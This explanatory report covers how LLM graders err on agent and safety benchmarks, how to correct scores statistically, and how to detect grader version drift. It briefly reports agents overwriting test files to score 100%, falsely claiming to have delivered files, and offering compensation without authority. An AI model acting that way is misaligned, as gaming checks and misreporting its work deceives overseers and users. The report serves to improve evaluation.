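The benchmarks have different tasks, so the table doesn't show which method is better. Of the 11 wrong verdicts on tau2-bench, eight failed a successful agent and three passed an unsuccessful one. In one of those three, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without returning anything. The database had not changed, and the check did not require a return, so the agent passed, much like the do-nothing agent on tau-bench.

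Other researchers have started to automate these audits. The system in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) searches agents' records for faulty tasks. It also flags faulty tasks that the agent passed, which an audit of failures alone would miss.

### Misses and false alarms in safety tests

In a safety test, a missed violation can make a dangerous agent look safe, and people rarely recheck a record that passed. A reviewer can usually dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes. If nobody reviews the flagged records, false alarms do more harm, because they make a safe agent look dangerous and may lead its developer to make it refuse harmless requests.

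Suppose 20 of 1,000 records contain a violation, and reviewing a record takes 10.8 minutes, the average in the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues.

| | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 12 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Harmless records flagged | 10 of 980 | 98 of 980 |
| Correct verdicts | 98.2% | 90.1% |
| Time to review all flags | 4 hours | 21 hours |

The lenient grader is correct far more often, but the strict one finds seven more violations and adds 17 hours of review. For most safety tests, finding those violations is worth the extra time. By the same reasoning, the failures that Claude Opus 4.5 missed in RAND's AgentHarm test matter more than the good records that Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected.

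If a grader gives a reliable probability p that a record contains a violation, a developer can set the threshold from the two costs. Flagging the record is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M)

where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. If a miss is 50 times as costly, the developer should flag every record with a probability above about 2%.

Giving LLM graders more evidence can reduce misses but add false alarms. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared a grader that read the agent's record with one that inspected the end state using read-only tools. The first caught 60% of 127 confirmed harms, the second caught 78%, and together they caught 86%. A single grader with both kinds of evidence did no better than the two separate graders, partly because it inspected the end state less thoroughly.

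Only one of the three sets of tasks had enough harmless records to measure false alarms well. On that set, the record grader caught 41 of 61 harms and wrongly flagged 6 of 86 harmless records. Including the end-state grader's flags caught 6 more harms but added between 8 and 14 false alarms. Some of these added false alarms may have been real harms, because the people who labelled the records did not inspect the end state.

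A grader can also raise so many false alarms that reviewing its flags is impractical. When Lù and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to flag unintended side effects, only about 7% of its flags were right, which means it raised roughly 13 false alarms for each correct one.

### When to check the end state instead

A program that checks the end state should replace the LLM grader when the task has a definite result that the program can read, such as a file, a booking or a payment, and the developer can describe every acceptable version of it. The score then doesn't depend on what the agent claims to have done. The agent must not be able to alter the check. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, by overwriting the test files instead of doing any of the work.

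End-state checks miss anything that is not recorded in the end state, including false statements to the user. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which a tool rejected the delivery of audio clips. One agent apologised for the error and the other claimed to have delivered the clips, but the end-state check gave both full reward.

They also miss rules that an agent breaks on the way to a correct result. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success". Its researchers reviewed 32 such cases that an LLM grader had found in GPT-5's airline records and confirmed 30. In some, the agent offered compensation that it had no authority to offer.

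The number of rule violations is a poor measure of how serious they are. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet records with a perfect tau2-bench score. But the most common violation in Claude's records was sending text and a tool call in the same message, which is usually harmless.

A program can check some of these rules too if it reads the log of actions as well as the end state. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes 125 rules against forbidden actions. An LLM grader that read the full transcript missed 12 of the 27 violations that the rules caught. This comparison favours the rules because it leaves out any violations that the rules missed.

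It therefore makes sense to divide the work between programs and an LLM grader. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses programs for violations that they can verify directly and an LLM grader for cases where the request or the action needs interpretation. The grader sees the actions and their results but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark in which an LLM grader judges only qualities such as communication and cannot overrule a failed end-state check. Its verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 cases, and all 19 errors were passes wrongly marked as fails. In a safety test, the LLM grader should likewise be able to add a violation but not dismiss one that a program has verified.

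Before relying on an end-state check, a developer can test it on four runs of a task: one where the agent does nothing, one where it follows the expected solution, one where it reaches a valid result another way, and one where it completes the task but also deletes an unrelated file. The check should pass only the second and third runs, except on tasks where doing nothing is the right response. For those tasks, the developer also needs to check what the agent told the user.

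## Correcting the benchmark score for grader errors

When no program can replace the LLM grader, a developer who has measured the grader's errors can still correct the benchmark score for them. The simplest correction is a one-line formula that uses the share of answers the grader passed and the grader's sensitivity and specificity. It works only if those two rates hold for the system under test.

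### The correction formula

A grader passes a share q1 of the correct answers (its sensitivity). It also wrongly passes a share 1 − q0 of the wrong answers, where q0 is its specificity. If the true accuracy is θ, the share of all answers that it passes is

p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

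Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85% on Model A's answers, and passes 70% of them. Model A's true accuracy is (0.70 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1), or about 69%. Model B also scores 70%, but its wrong answers are more convincing, so the grader's specificity is only 70%. With the same sensitivity, Model B's true accuracy is 0.40 / 0.65, or about 62%, which is 7 points lower than Model A's.

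Model A's score hardly changes because the grader's two kinds of error nearly cancel out. At these rates, they cancel exactly when the true accuracy is 75%.

The formula can also give impossible values. With Model A's rates, a raw score of 10% becomes −6%, because even a model that got every answer wrong should get a raw score of 15%. A negative result means the samples were too small or the rates don't apply to this model.

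### Uncertainty in the error rates

Developers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration sample, a set of answers that both people and the grader have scored. Random error in these estimates carries over into the corrected score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, gives its variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

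Here n is the number of benchmark answers that the grader scored, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration sample. The table applies the formula to the two models, each with 1,000 benchmark answers and its own calibration sample of 50 wrong and 50 correct answers. It shows standard errors (the typical size of a random error) in percentage points.

| Source of uncertainty | Model A | Model B |
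|---|---|---|
| Specificity, from 50 wrong answers | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Sensitivity, from 50 correct answers | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Share passed, from 1,000 answers | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Combined | 3.8 | 5.3 |

Model A's 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 76%. The 7-point gap between the models has a standard error of 6.5 points, so it could easily be chance. The raw scores were misleading, but 200 human labels are too few to show which model is better.

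Grading more answers reduces only the third row, and it can make an uncorrected comparison more misleading. If a grader favours one of two equally good models by 2 points, the difference is about three standard errors with 10,000 answers per model, so it would be significant in a standard test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against running significance tests on raw grader scores for this reason. In the paper's simulations with scores on a scale, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement between people and the grader was "almost perfect" by several common measures.

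### When human labels alone are better

The developer could also ignore the grader and report the share of the human-labelled answers that people accepted. This is sometimes more precise than the corrected score, because the correction divides by q0 + q1 − 1 (Youden's J), which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. When the grader is poor, dividing by this small number greatly magnifies random error.

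*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* calculates when the correction works better than using the same number of human labels directly, assuming unlimited grader verdicts. The correction helps most for a model with 50% accuracy, but even then, if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. If both are 90%, the correction works better for models with a true accuracy between 17% and 83%.

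The paper tested the formula on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. GPT-4.1 mini graded the same comparisons for six older models, and a tenth of the human votes served as the calibration sample. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average. None of the seven graders, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena for the correction to beat human votes alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, a different set of comparisons.

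The paper also gives an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval narrower than 10 points, for a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. But the paper's formula gives about 360 labels, split evenly between correct and wrong answers. Even 360 is unusually low, because the corrected accuracy in the example is 0% and the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. With the same grader and a raw score of 70%, a developer would need about 540 labels.

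### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, usually makes better use of the same labels. It measures how far above or below the human average the grader's average score is on the labelled answers, then subtracts that difference from the grader's average score on the rest. It doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity.

Suppose the grader passes 70% of Model B's 1,000 unlabelled answers. On another 100 answers, people accept 62 and the grader passes 71. The grader's pass rate is 9 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 9 = 61%.

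A tuned version, PPI++, adjusts how much the estimate relies on the grader:

estimate = human average + λ × (grader's average on unlabelled answers − grader's average on labelled answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 gives the human average alone. The best λ depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the human ones, so a poor grader gets little weight and does little harm to the estimate.

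Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derived the variance of each method. Their formulas give these standard errors, in percentage points, for the two models with 100 randomly chosen human labels and 1,000 other answers that only the grader scored:

| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Correction formula | 3.8 | 5.6 |
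| Prediction-powered inference | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Tuned version | 2.9 | 3.7 |

For Model B, the correction formula is worse than ignoring the grader, but prediction-powered inference still helps. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the correction formula in large samples. For pass-or-fail scores, the tuned version has the lowest variance possible under their assumptions. The labelled answers must be a random sample of the answers to be scored.

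A stratified sample gives nearly the same precision as the tuned version without special software. The developer has people label 70 answers that the grader passed and 30 that it failed, to match the 70% pass rate. If people accept 58 of the passes and 3 of the failures, the estimate is 0.70 × 58/70 + 0.30 × 3/30, or 61%. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) also recommends starting with a simple human-labelled sample organised by the grader's scores, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify the extra work.

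The correction formula works better than prediction-powered inference when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration sample and the benchmark. Suppose a developer checks Model A's grader on an older set of answers, half of which are wrong. If the grader's error rates are the same there, the formula still gives 69%. Prediction-powered inference gives 65% because the grader overstates the score by 5 points on the older set but by only about 1 point on the benchmark.

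### How many human labels are needed

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning how many human labels to collect. The developer first decides how many the study would need without a grader. The grader then scores every answer, and people score a random subset. Kim's method predicts the missing human scores from the grader's scores and uses the subset to correct the average error of those predictions. Because the subset is random, the estimate stays valid even if the predictions are poor.

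The savings depend on ρ², the squared correlation between the predicted and actual human scores. If the study would need n* human labels without a grader, and the grader scores N answers, the number of labels needed is

n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

With n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.70, 65 human labels are enough if the grader scores 2,000 answers. If it scores only 400, the formula requires 93 human labels, so a developer who can collect 100 still has enough. Grading more answers can't reduce the number of human labels required below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

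These 200 labels, or their equivalent, give a margin of error of about 7 points for a model with 50% accuracy. Most comparisons between leading models need more precision. The following table shows roughly how many human labels are needed for a model with 50% accuracy if the grader can score unlimited answers.

| Margin of error (95%) | No grader | ρ² = 0.2 | ρ² = 0.5 | ρ² = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
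| ±10 points | 96 | 77 | 48 | 29 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 307 | 192 | 115 |
| ±3 points | 1,067 | 854 | 534 | 320 |

In the running example, ρ² is 0.65 for Model A and 0.48 for Model B. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests that a grader is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Arawjo's free software, evalstats, applies prediction-powered inference to a spreadsheet of scores. It does not report statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

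Kim's numbers depend on correct human scores and a good estimate of ρ² from a pilot study. If the pilot overestimates ρ², the study will have too few labels, so it is safer to plan with a value near the lower end of the pilot's confidence interval.

A developer can need fewer labels overall by labelling a larger share of the answers the grader handles badly, and the reduction is greater when the grader is much better on some kinds of answer than on others. In one of Kim's examples, ρ² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 answers and 0.3 for the other half. The best plan is to label 33 answers from the first half and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Labelling both halves at the same rate would take about 101. The largest reduction Kim reports is 12.9%, and it was barely 2% when ρ² was 0.6 for one group and 0.3 for the other.

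Another way to reduce random error is to rule out implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the grader's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a range based on the labelled answers. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the other methods tested. A version that grouped answers by the grader's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. The restriction can bias the estimate if the true rates lie outside the range, which is fairly likely because the default range is only a 75% interval.

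### The limit on savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no other correction can do much better. When scores are pass-or-fail and the human labels are a random sample, no unbiased method can give a more precise estimate than 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as many human labels would give alone. Kim's minimum of n*(1 − ρ²) labels is the same limit.

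They also proved that this factor is at most 2 when the grader's rate of agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's accuracy. In that case, the developer still needs at least half as many human labels as without a grader. The benefit is small because even a poor grader can reach high agreement on a strong model. If a model gets 90% of its answers right, a grader with 92% sensitivity and 52% specificity agrees with people on 88% of them, but its ρ² is only 0.16, so it saves at most 16% of the labels.

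The limit of 2 doesn't apply when grading is much easier than the task, for example because the grader has a reference answer. If the grader makes a quarter as many errors as the tested model, the limit rises to 8. In the running example, the grader agrees with people on 92% of Model A's answers, well above the model's 69% accuracy, and the human labels are worth up to 2.9 times their number. The limit therefore matters most for open-ended work by the newest models, where graders may be no better at recognising good answers than the models are at producing them. Human labels also cost most for those tasks.

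Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using one model's answers as the key for grading another's. The factor stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 graded answers on MT-Bench, the factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, using a grader that gives a probability instead of a verdict worked somewhat better, and the factor slightly exceeded 2 for a model a little weaker than the grader.

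### Testing whether a failure rate is low enough

Safety testers often need to know whether a model's failure rate is below a fixed limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the correction to this problem. It converts the limit on true failures into a limit on the rate at which the grader flags answers, then lowers that limit to allow for uncertainty in the grader's error rates.

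Suppose a developer allows a model to fail on at most 25% of prompts and accepts a 5% risk of approving a model that fails more often. The grader flags 90% of the failures and 10% of the good answers, so a model at the limit would have 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 75%, or 30%, of its answers flagged. The next table shows how far below 30% the flagged share must be for approval with 10,000 grader verdicts and 100 human labels, assuming 25 of those labels are failures.

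| Method | Result needed for approval | Equivalent true failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | At most 17 failures in 100 | 17% |
| Grader with estimated error rates | Under 25% flagged | 19% |
| Grader with exactly known error rates | Under 29% flagged | 24% |

Most of the lost precision comes from having to estimate the grader's error rates. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "Oracle Gap". More human labels would narrow it, but it would remain however many grader verdicts were added. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies, prediction-powered inference was usually better than their own method at approving models that deserved it. They still prefer their method because it shows how the grader's errors affect the decision.

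The paper describes its control of wrongful approvals as guaranteed, but the theorem allows the risk to exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow. The excess could matter when failures are rare. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no failures, in which case the developer cannot estimate how many failures the grader catches.

### When the correction makes a score worse

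The correction assumes that the error rates in the calibration sample also hold for the benchmark. Suppose a developer measures them on easy questions, where the grader's specificity for Model B is 95% instead of 70%. The formula then raises Model B's score from 70% to 72%, although its true accuracy is 62%.

Comparisons go wrong in a similar way when a developer measures the grader's error rates on one model and applies them to another to avoid labelling each new model's answers. A grader's error rates can differ between models, for example because of self-preference, and the correction divides the resulting error by J. If two equally good models score 63% and 69% because the grader is more lenient with one of them, correcting both scores with a J of 0.8 widens the gap from 6 to 7.5 points. With a J of 0.3, it widens to 20 points.

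*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this problem in real data from MMLU-Pro. Two graders marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points, so a negative number means Qwen appears better.

| Subject and grader | True lead | Raw scores | Formula, shared error rates | Formula, separate error rates | PPI++, separate labels |
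|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

With shared error rates, the formula's estimates were further from the truth than the raw scores in all four comparisons. Their confidence intervals all excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident that Qwen was better. Using separate error rates avoided this false confidence, but the intervals in biology were about 100 points wide or more because the graders could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J was 0.09 for Mistral Large and 0.18 for Gemma 4).

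PPI++ did best overall, although it overstated Gemma's lead in biology by about 9 or 10 points. This is surprising because PPI++ should be unbiased. One possible reason is that the calibration questions happened to differ from the test questions.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, all with confidence intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the developer should not use the same error rates for both models. Using the same rates can be wrong even if the interval includes zero, since both maths comparisons passed this check and gave the wrong answer. The check also requires labels for both models, so sharing error rates saves much less labelling.

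Even a grader with a high agreement rate can rank models wrongly. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader with 95% agreement could score one model 5 points too high and another 5 points too low. Without further information, its raw scores can reliably rank two models only if those scores are more than 10 points apart.

A grader's error rates can also change between versions of the same system. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared 20 pairs of coding-agent versions on 250 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, treating test results as the correct grades. Correcting the new version's score with error rates from the old one raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of the increase came from random error in the old rates, which the correction formula magnifies. But the graders also accepted a larger share of failed code changes when they came from more capable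 agents, so using error rates measured on an old version can make an upgrade look better than it is.

Sometimes the developer knows what makes the error rates vary. If a grader is more lenient with long answers, for instance, the poster for *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests measuring the rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group's score and then averaging the results, weighted by group size. This requires enough labels in each group.

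Otherwise, the safest way to compare two versions is to label outputs from both on the same tasks. The grader may then save very few labels. In Li's study, adding the grader's verdicts to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%, about as much as labelling 9 more tasks. Two versions of an agent usually succeed and fail on the same tasks, so only a few tasks show a difference for the grader to detect. Its errors on those tasks add noise unless it makes the same mistake on both versions.

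## Checking again when the grader changes

Validating a grader measures its error rates for one configuration and for the kind of output in the calibration sample. If either changes, those error rates may no longer hold, even if the benchmark's questions stay the same.

### Why a validation expires

Providers regularly withdraw models, including the dated versions that developers choose because they are not supposed to change. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, o3-mini, o4-mini and several versions of GPT-4 had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 follow on 14 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced these two shutdowns only three months ahead. It can withdraw preview models with two weeks' notice.

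Artificial Analysis still grades HealthBench with GPT-4.1, so it will soon need another grader. It used three graders in succession for its own AA-Omniscience benchmark between January and August 2026, and replaced the first because Google was retiring that model.

Editing a grader's prompt can change scores as much as replacing its model. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro stricter instructions for grading summaries, such as choosing the lower score when in doubt. Average scores fell by 10 to 23 points out of 100, depending on the criterion, and only 26% of the overall scores stayed the same.

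A validation can also become outdated when the grader stays the same, because newer systems produce different outputs. The graders in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, for example, accepted a larger share of failed code changes from more capable agents. Rescoring old outputs cannot reveal this problem, so the developer needs human labels for some of the new outputs.

### The essay-scoring audit

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) examined how severely LLM graders mark essays and how much this changes between versions. The study used 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which twelve graders each scored three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the graders also scored 1,400 English essays. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

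Llama 3.3 70B's scores averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points below, a difference of 219 points. Yet their correlations with the human scores were almost the same (0.50 and 0.53), so a developer who looked only at correlations would have thought the two graders were interchangeable. On the English essays, the strictest and most lenient graders differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

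Five pairs of graders were older and newer models from the same company:

| Change of grader | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes in severity were larger than chance would explain. They went in both directions, even within the Sonnet family, so a developer cannot assume that newer graders are stricter. Agreement with people also clearly changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would change.

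If a school used Sonnet 4.5 one year and Sonnet 4.6 the next, its average would drop by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. In simulations, Sunkavalli removed this false drop by comparing each version's scores with human scores on 100 essays and correcting its average. The remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of cases. Individual scores improved much less, with the typical error across all the graders falling only from 191 to 160 points, because the gap between each grader's scores and human scores also varied from essay to essay.

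Sunkavalli also simulated a simple monitor, in which both versions score the same essays and a paired t-test compares the results. With 20 essays, each scored three times per version, it detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change in Opus required about 100 essays. The monitor needs no human scores because it only tests whether the two versions differ.

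The provider cut off Sunkavalli's access to Sonnet 4 during the study, so that model has no scores for the English essays. The audit took about 110,000 requests and cost roughly $460.

### What the essay results mean for benchmarks

The size of these shifts is a poor guide to other tasks. Even on the same Brazilian essays, some graders' severity moved by almost 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores when Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones. The graders also had no reference answers and had to answer within 100 tokens, which left no room to reason first.

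The closest comparison is with benchmarks that average ratings on a scale or require a minimum score to pass. A grader that matches short answers against a reference has less room to be strict or lenient. In pairwise grading, a grader that is equally strict with both answers still picks the same winner. On a scale, equal strictness preserves the ranking only if the same grader version scored every system.

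The 20-essay monitor may also be far too small for a pass-or-fail benchmark. Suppose a new grader version turns 6% of all answers from fail to pass and 4% from pass to fail. The benchmark score rises by 2 points, and detecting that change 80% of the time would take about 2,000 answers. If the new version still changed 10% of the verdicts, but 8% went from fail to pass and 2% from pass to fail, the score would rise by 6 points and about 210 answers would be enough.

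### Whether a newer grader is better

A replacement grader is not always an improvement. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) studied two kinds of upgrade, one to larger Qwen3 models (from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters) and the other through four successive MiniMax releases (from M2 to M2.7). It compared each grader with the next on three sets of answer pairs with human labels.

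Among the Qwen3 models, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters clearly improved accuracy, and only on two of the three test sets. On LLMBar, which contains deliberately misleading answers, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. On PandaLM, a broader set, the largest Qwen3 model was no more accurate than the smallest (77% against 78%). Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points between MiniMax releases, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The newest release still changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, at the top of the range for the four releases.

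Two graders with equal accuracy can still make different mistakes, so these results don't show that one MiniMax release can replace another without affecting a leaderboard. Zhang and Yang (2026) studied this more directly in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They had older and newer versions of three open-weight graders score the same 220 to 300 machine-learning research proposals, then compared each version's top 30%.

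| Upgrade | Change in average (standard deviations) | Top 30% replaced | Beyond reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, not significant | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Gemma's average barely moved because the newer version was stricter with the weakest third of proposals and more lenient with the strongest third, which partly cancelled out. On a benchmark, a change like this would widen the gap between weak and strong systems.

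The newer Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which made it useless for ranking them. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so a developer who read only the explanations might not have noticed the problem. On code reviews, the same version could still tell good work from bad.

### A live index replaces its graders

On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) made GPT-5.6 Luna the grader for three benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. Luna replaced GPT-4o on Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3 235B on a test of long documents and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on AA-Omniscience. Scores rose slightly, which the company attributes to better grading. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points, for Muse Spark 1.2. The leading models stayed the same.

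The company applied the new methodology to all published results, so readers could still compare old and new models. But it updated the tasks and grading of a customer service benchmark at the same time, so the LLM graders may not account for the whole change. A component's score can also change a lot while the index changes only a little. The announcement does not break the changes down by component or explain why Muse Spark gained the most.

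### Anchor sets

An anchor set is a fixed collection of outputs that a developer rescores from time to time. The outputs never change, so a clear shift in their average score must come from the grader. Without anchors, a developer who sees a product's scores fall cannot tell whether the product got worse or the grader got stricter.

Li tested this method in simulated monitoring of chat answers and summaries. Partway through each run, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, which raised average scores on most criteria by 2 to 7 points out of 100. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 new outputs, the monitor detected the change in only 7% of runs. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five new outputs, it detected the change in all 60 runs on chat answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries.

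Repeating an ordinary significance test too often causes false alarms. When Li ran one after every new anchor score, it raised an alarm in 75% of the chat runs in which nothing had changed. Li's own test, which allows for continuous checking, did so in 3%. A developer who checks once a month can instead use an ordinary test with a stricter threshold. Over a year, twelve independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, but at the 0.4% level the chance is below 5%.

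Anchors need human labels if the developer also wants to know which version of the grader is more accurate. The original calibration sample already has these labels, so it can serve as the anchor set. The set should include good, bad and borderline outputs from several systems.

Even then, an anchor set can misstate the size of a change. When Zhang and Yang moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the two versions put 12.5% of the anchors on opposite sides of the cut-off, compared with 33% of a larger set of proposals. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the change. Anchors also go out of date as systems improve, so the developer should add newly labelled outputs and keep the old ones for comparison.

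### A routine and its costs

The following routine needs only a script and a spreadsheet:

1. **Pin the version.** Use a dated model name instead of one that always points to the latest version, and keep the prompt and rubric in the benchmark's own files. OpenAI's service for storing reusable prompts, for example, had a shutdown date of 30 November 2026. Downloading an open-weight model is the only sure way to keep a grader available.
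2. **Keep the anchors and all old outputs.** Storage costs almost nothing, and without the old outputs nobody can rescore them later.
3. **Rescore the anchors on a schedule,** for example once a month, and whenever the model, prompt, rubric or settings change. At Li's price of $0.00156 per short answer, 200 anchors cost 31 cents. At DRBench Pro's 27 cents per long report, they cost $54.
4. **Rescore old outputs before comparing them with new ones.** At Li's price, regrading one model's answers to all 4,326 SimpleQA questions would cost about $7, or roughly $200 for 30 models. Regrading DRBench Pro's 2,304 reports would cost another $629.
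5. **Label new outputs** after a change of grader, and when a much stronger or different kind of system joins the benchmark. At 10.8 minutes each, the average for agent records in the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, 100 labels take 18 hours.

Human labelling is by far the largest cost for short answers, but for agents the grading itself can be expensive. Grading one PaperBench attempt costs $66, so grading 200 anchors would cost $13,200. However, each attempt contains about 400 pass-or-fail points, so ten attempts would provide roughly 4,000 verdicts for $660. Verdicts on the same attempt are related, so they are less informative than 4,000 independent verdicts.

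If the anchors reveal a change, the right response depends on what changed. Zhang and Yang suggest these rules, which they tested with 48 anchors and about 200 requests to the grader:

| Result on the anchors | Response |
|---|---|
| More than half the scores are identical, or good and flawed work score almost the same | Do not use the new grader |
| The two versions rank outputs less consistently than either does on a rerun | Rescore everything or keep the old grader |
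| More than 10% of outputs cross the pass mark, but the ranking holds | Correct the new scores using the anchors |

They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data. The 50% limit makes sense only for scores on a scale, since a pass-or-fail grader may correctly pass most answers. In their larger set of proposals, all three upgrades changed the ranking more than a rerun did, so rescoring everything is the safest default when the developer has the resources.

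### What to disclose about a grader

A reader can judge a score more easily if the benchmark report includes:

- the grading model's exact version, the provider, the dates of use, and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort
- the full prompt and rubric, and whether the grader saw a reference answer
- how the code handles ties, failed requests and verdicts it cannot read, and how often each occurred
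- how many outputs people labelled, who these people were, how the developer chose the outputs, and how many correct and wrong answers the grader passed and failed, separately for each system if possible
- the results of repeat runs and, for pairwise grading, of swapping the answers
- every change of grader since the first published score, and which older results the developer rescored

Some projects already publish much of this. Artificial Analysis names its grading models, states their reasoning effort and publishes several of the prompts. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) lists model identifiers and access dates for closed models and describes its leaderboard as a time-stamped snapshot. *JudgeSense* (2026) releases all 31,194 grader responses behind its results, along with each response's settings and the model name the provider returned.

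Saving the raw responses matters because a fault in the code can look like a change in the grader. Yang, Hou and Yang had pairs of graders debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 points between the first round and the final verdict. But when the code could not read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for the first answer. The researchers had not saved the responses, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from correcting those default votes.
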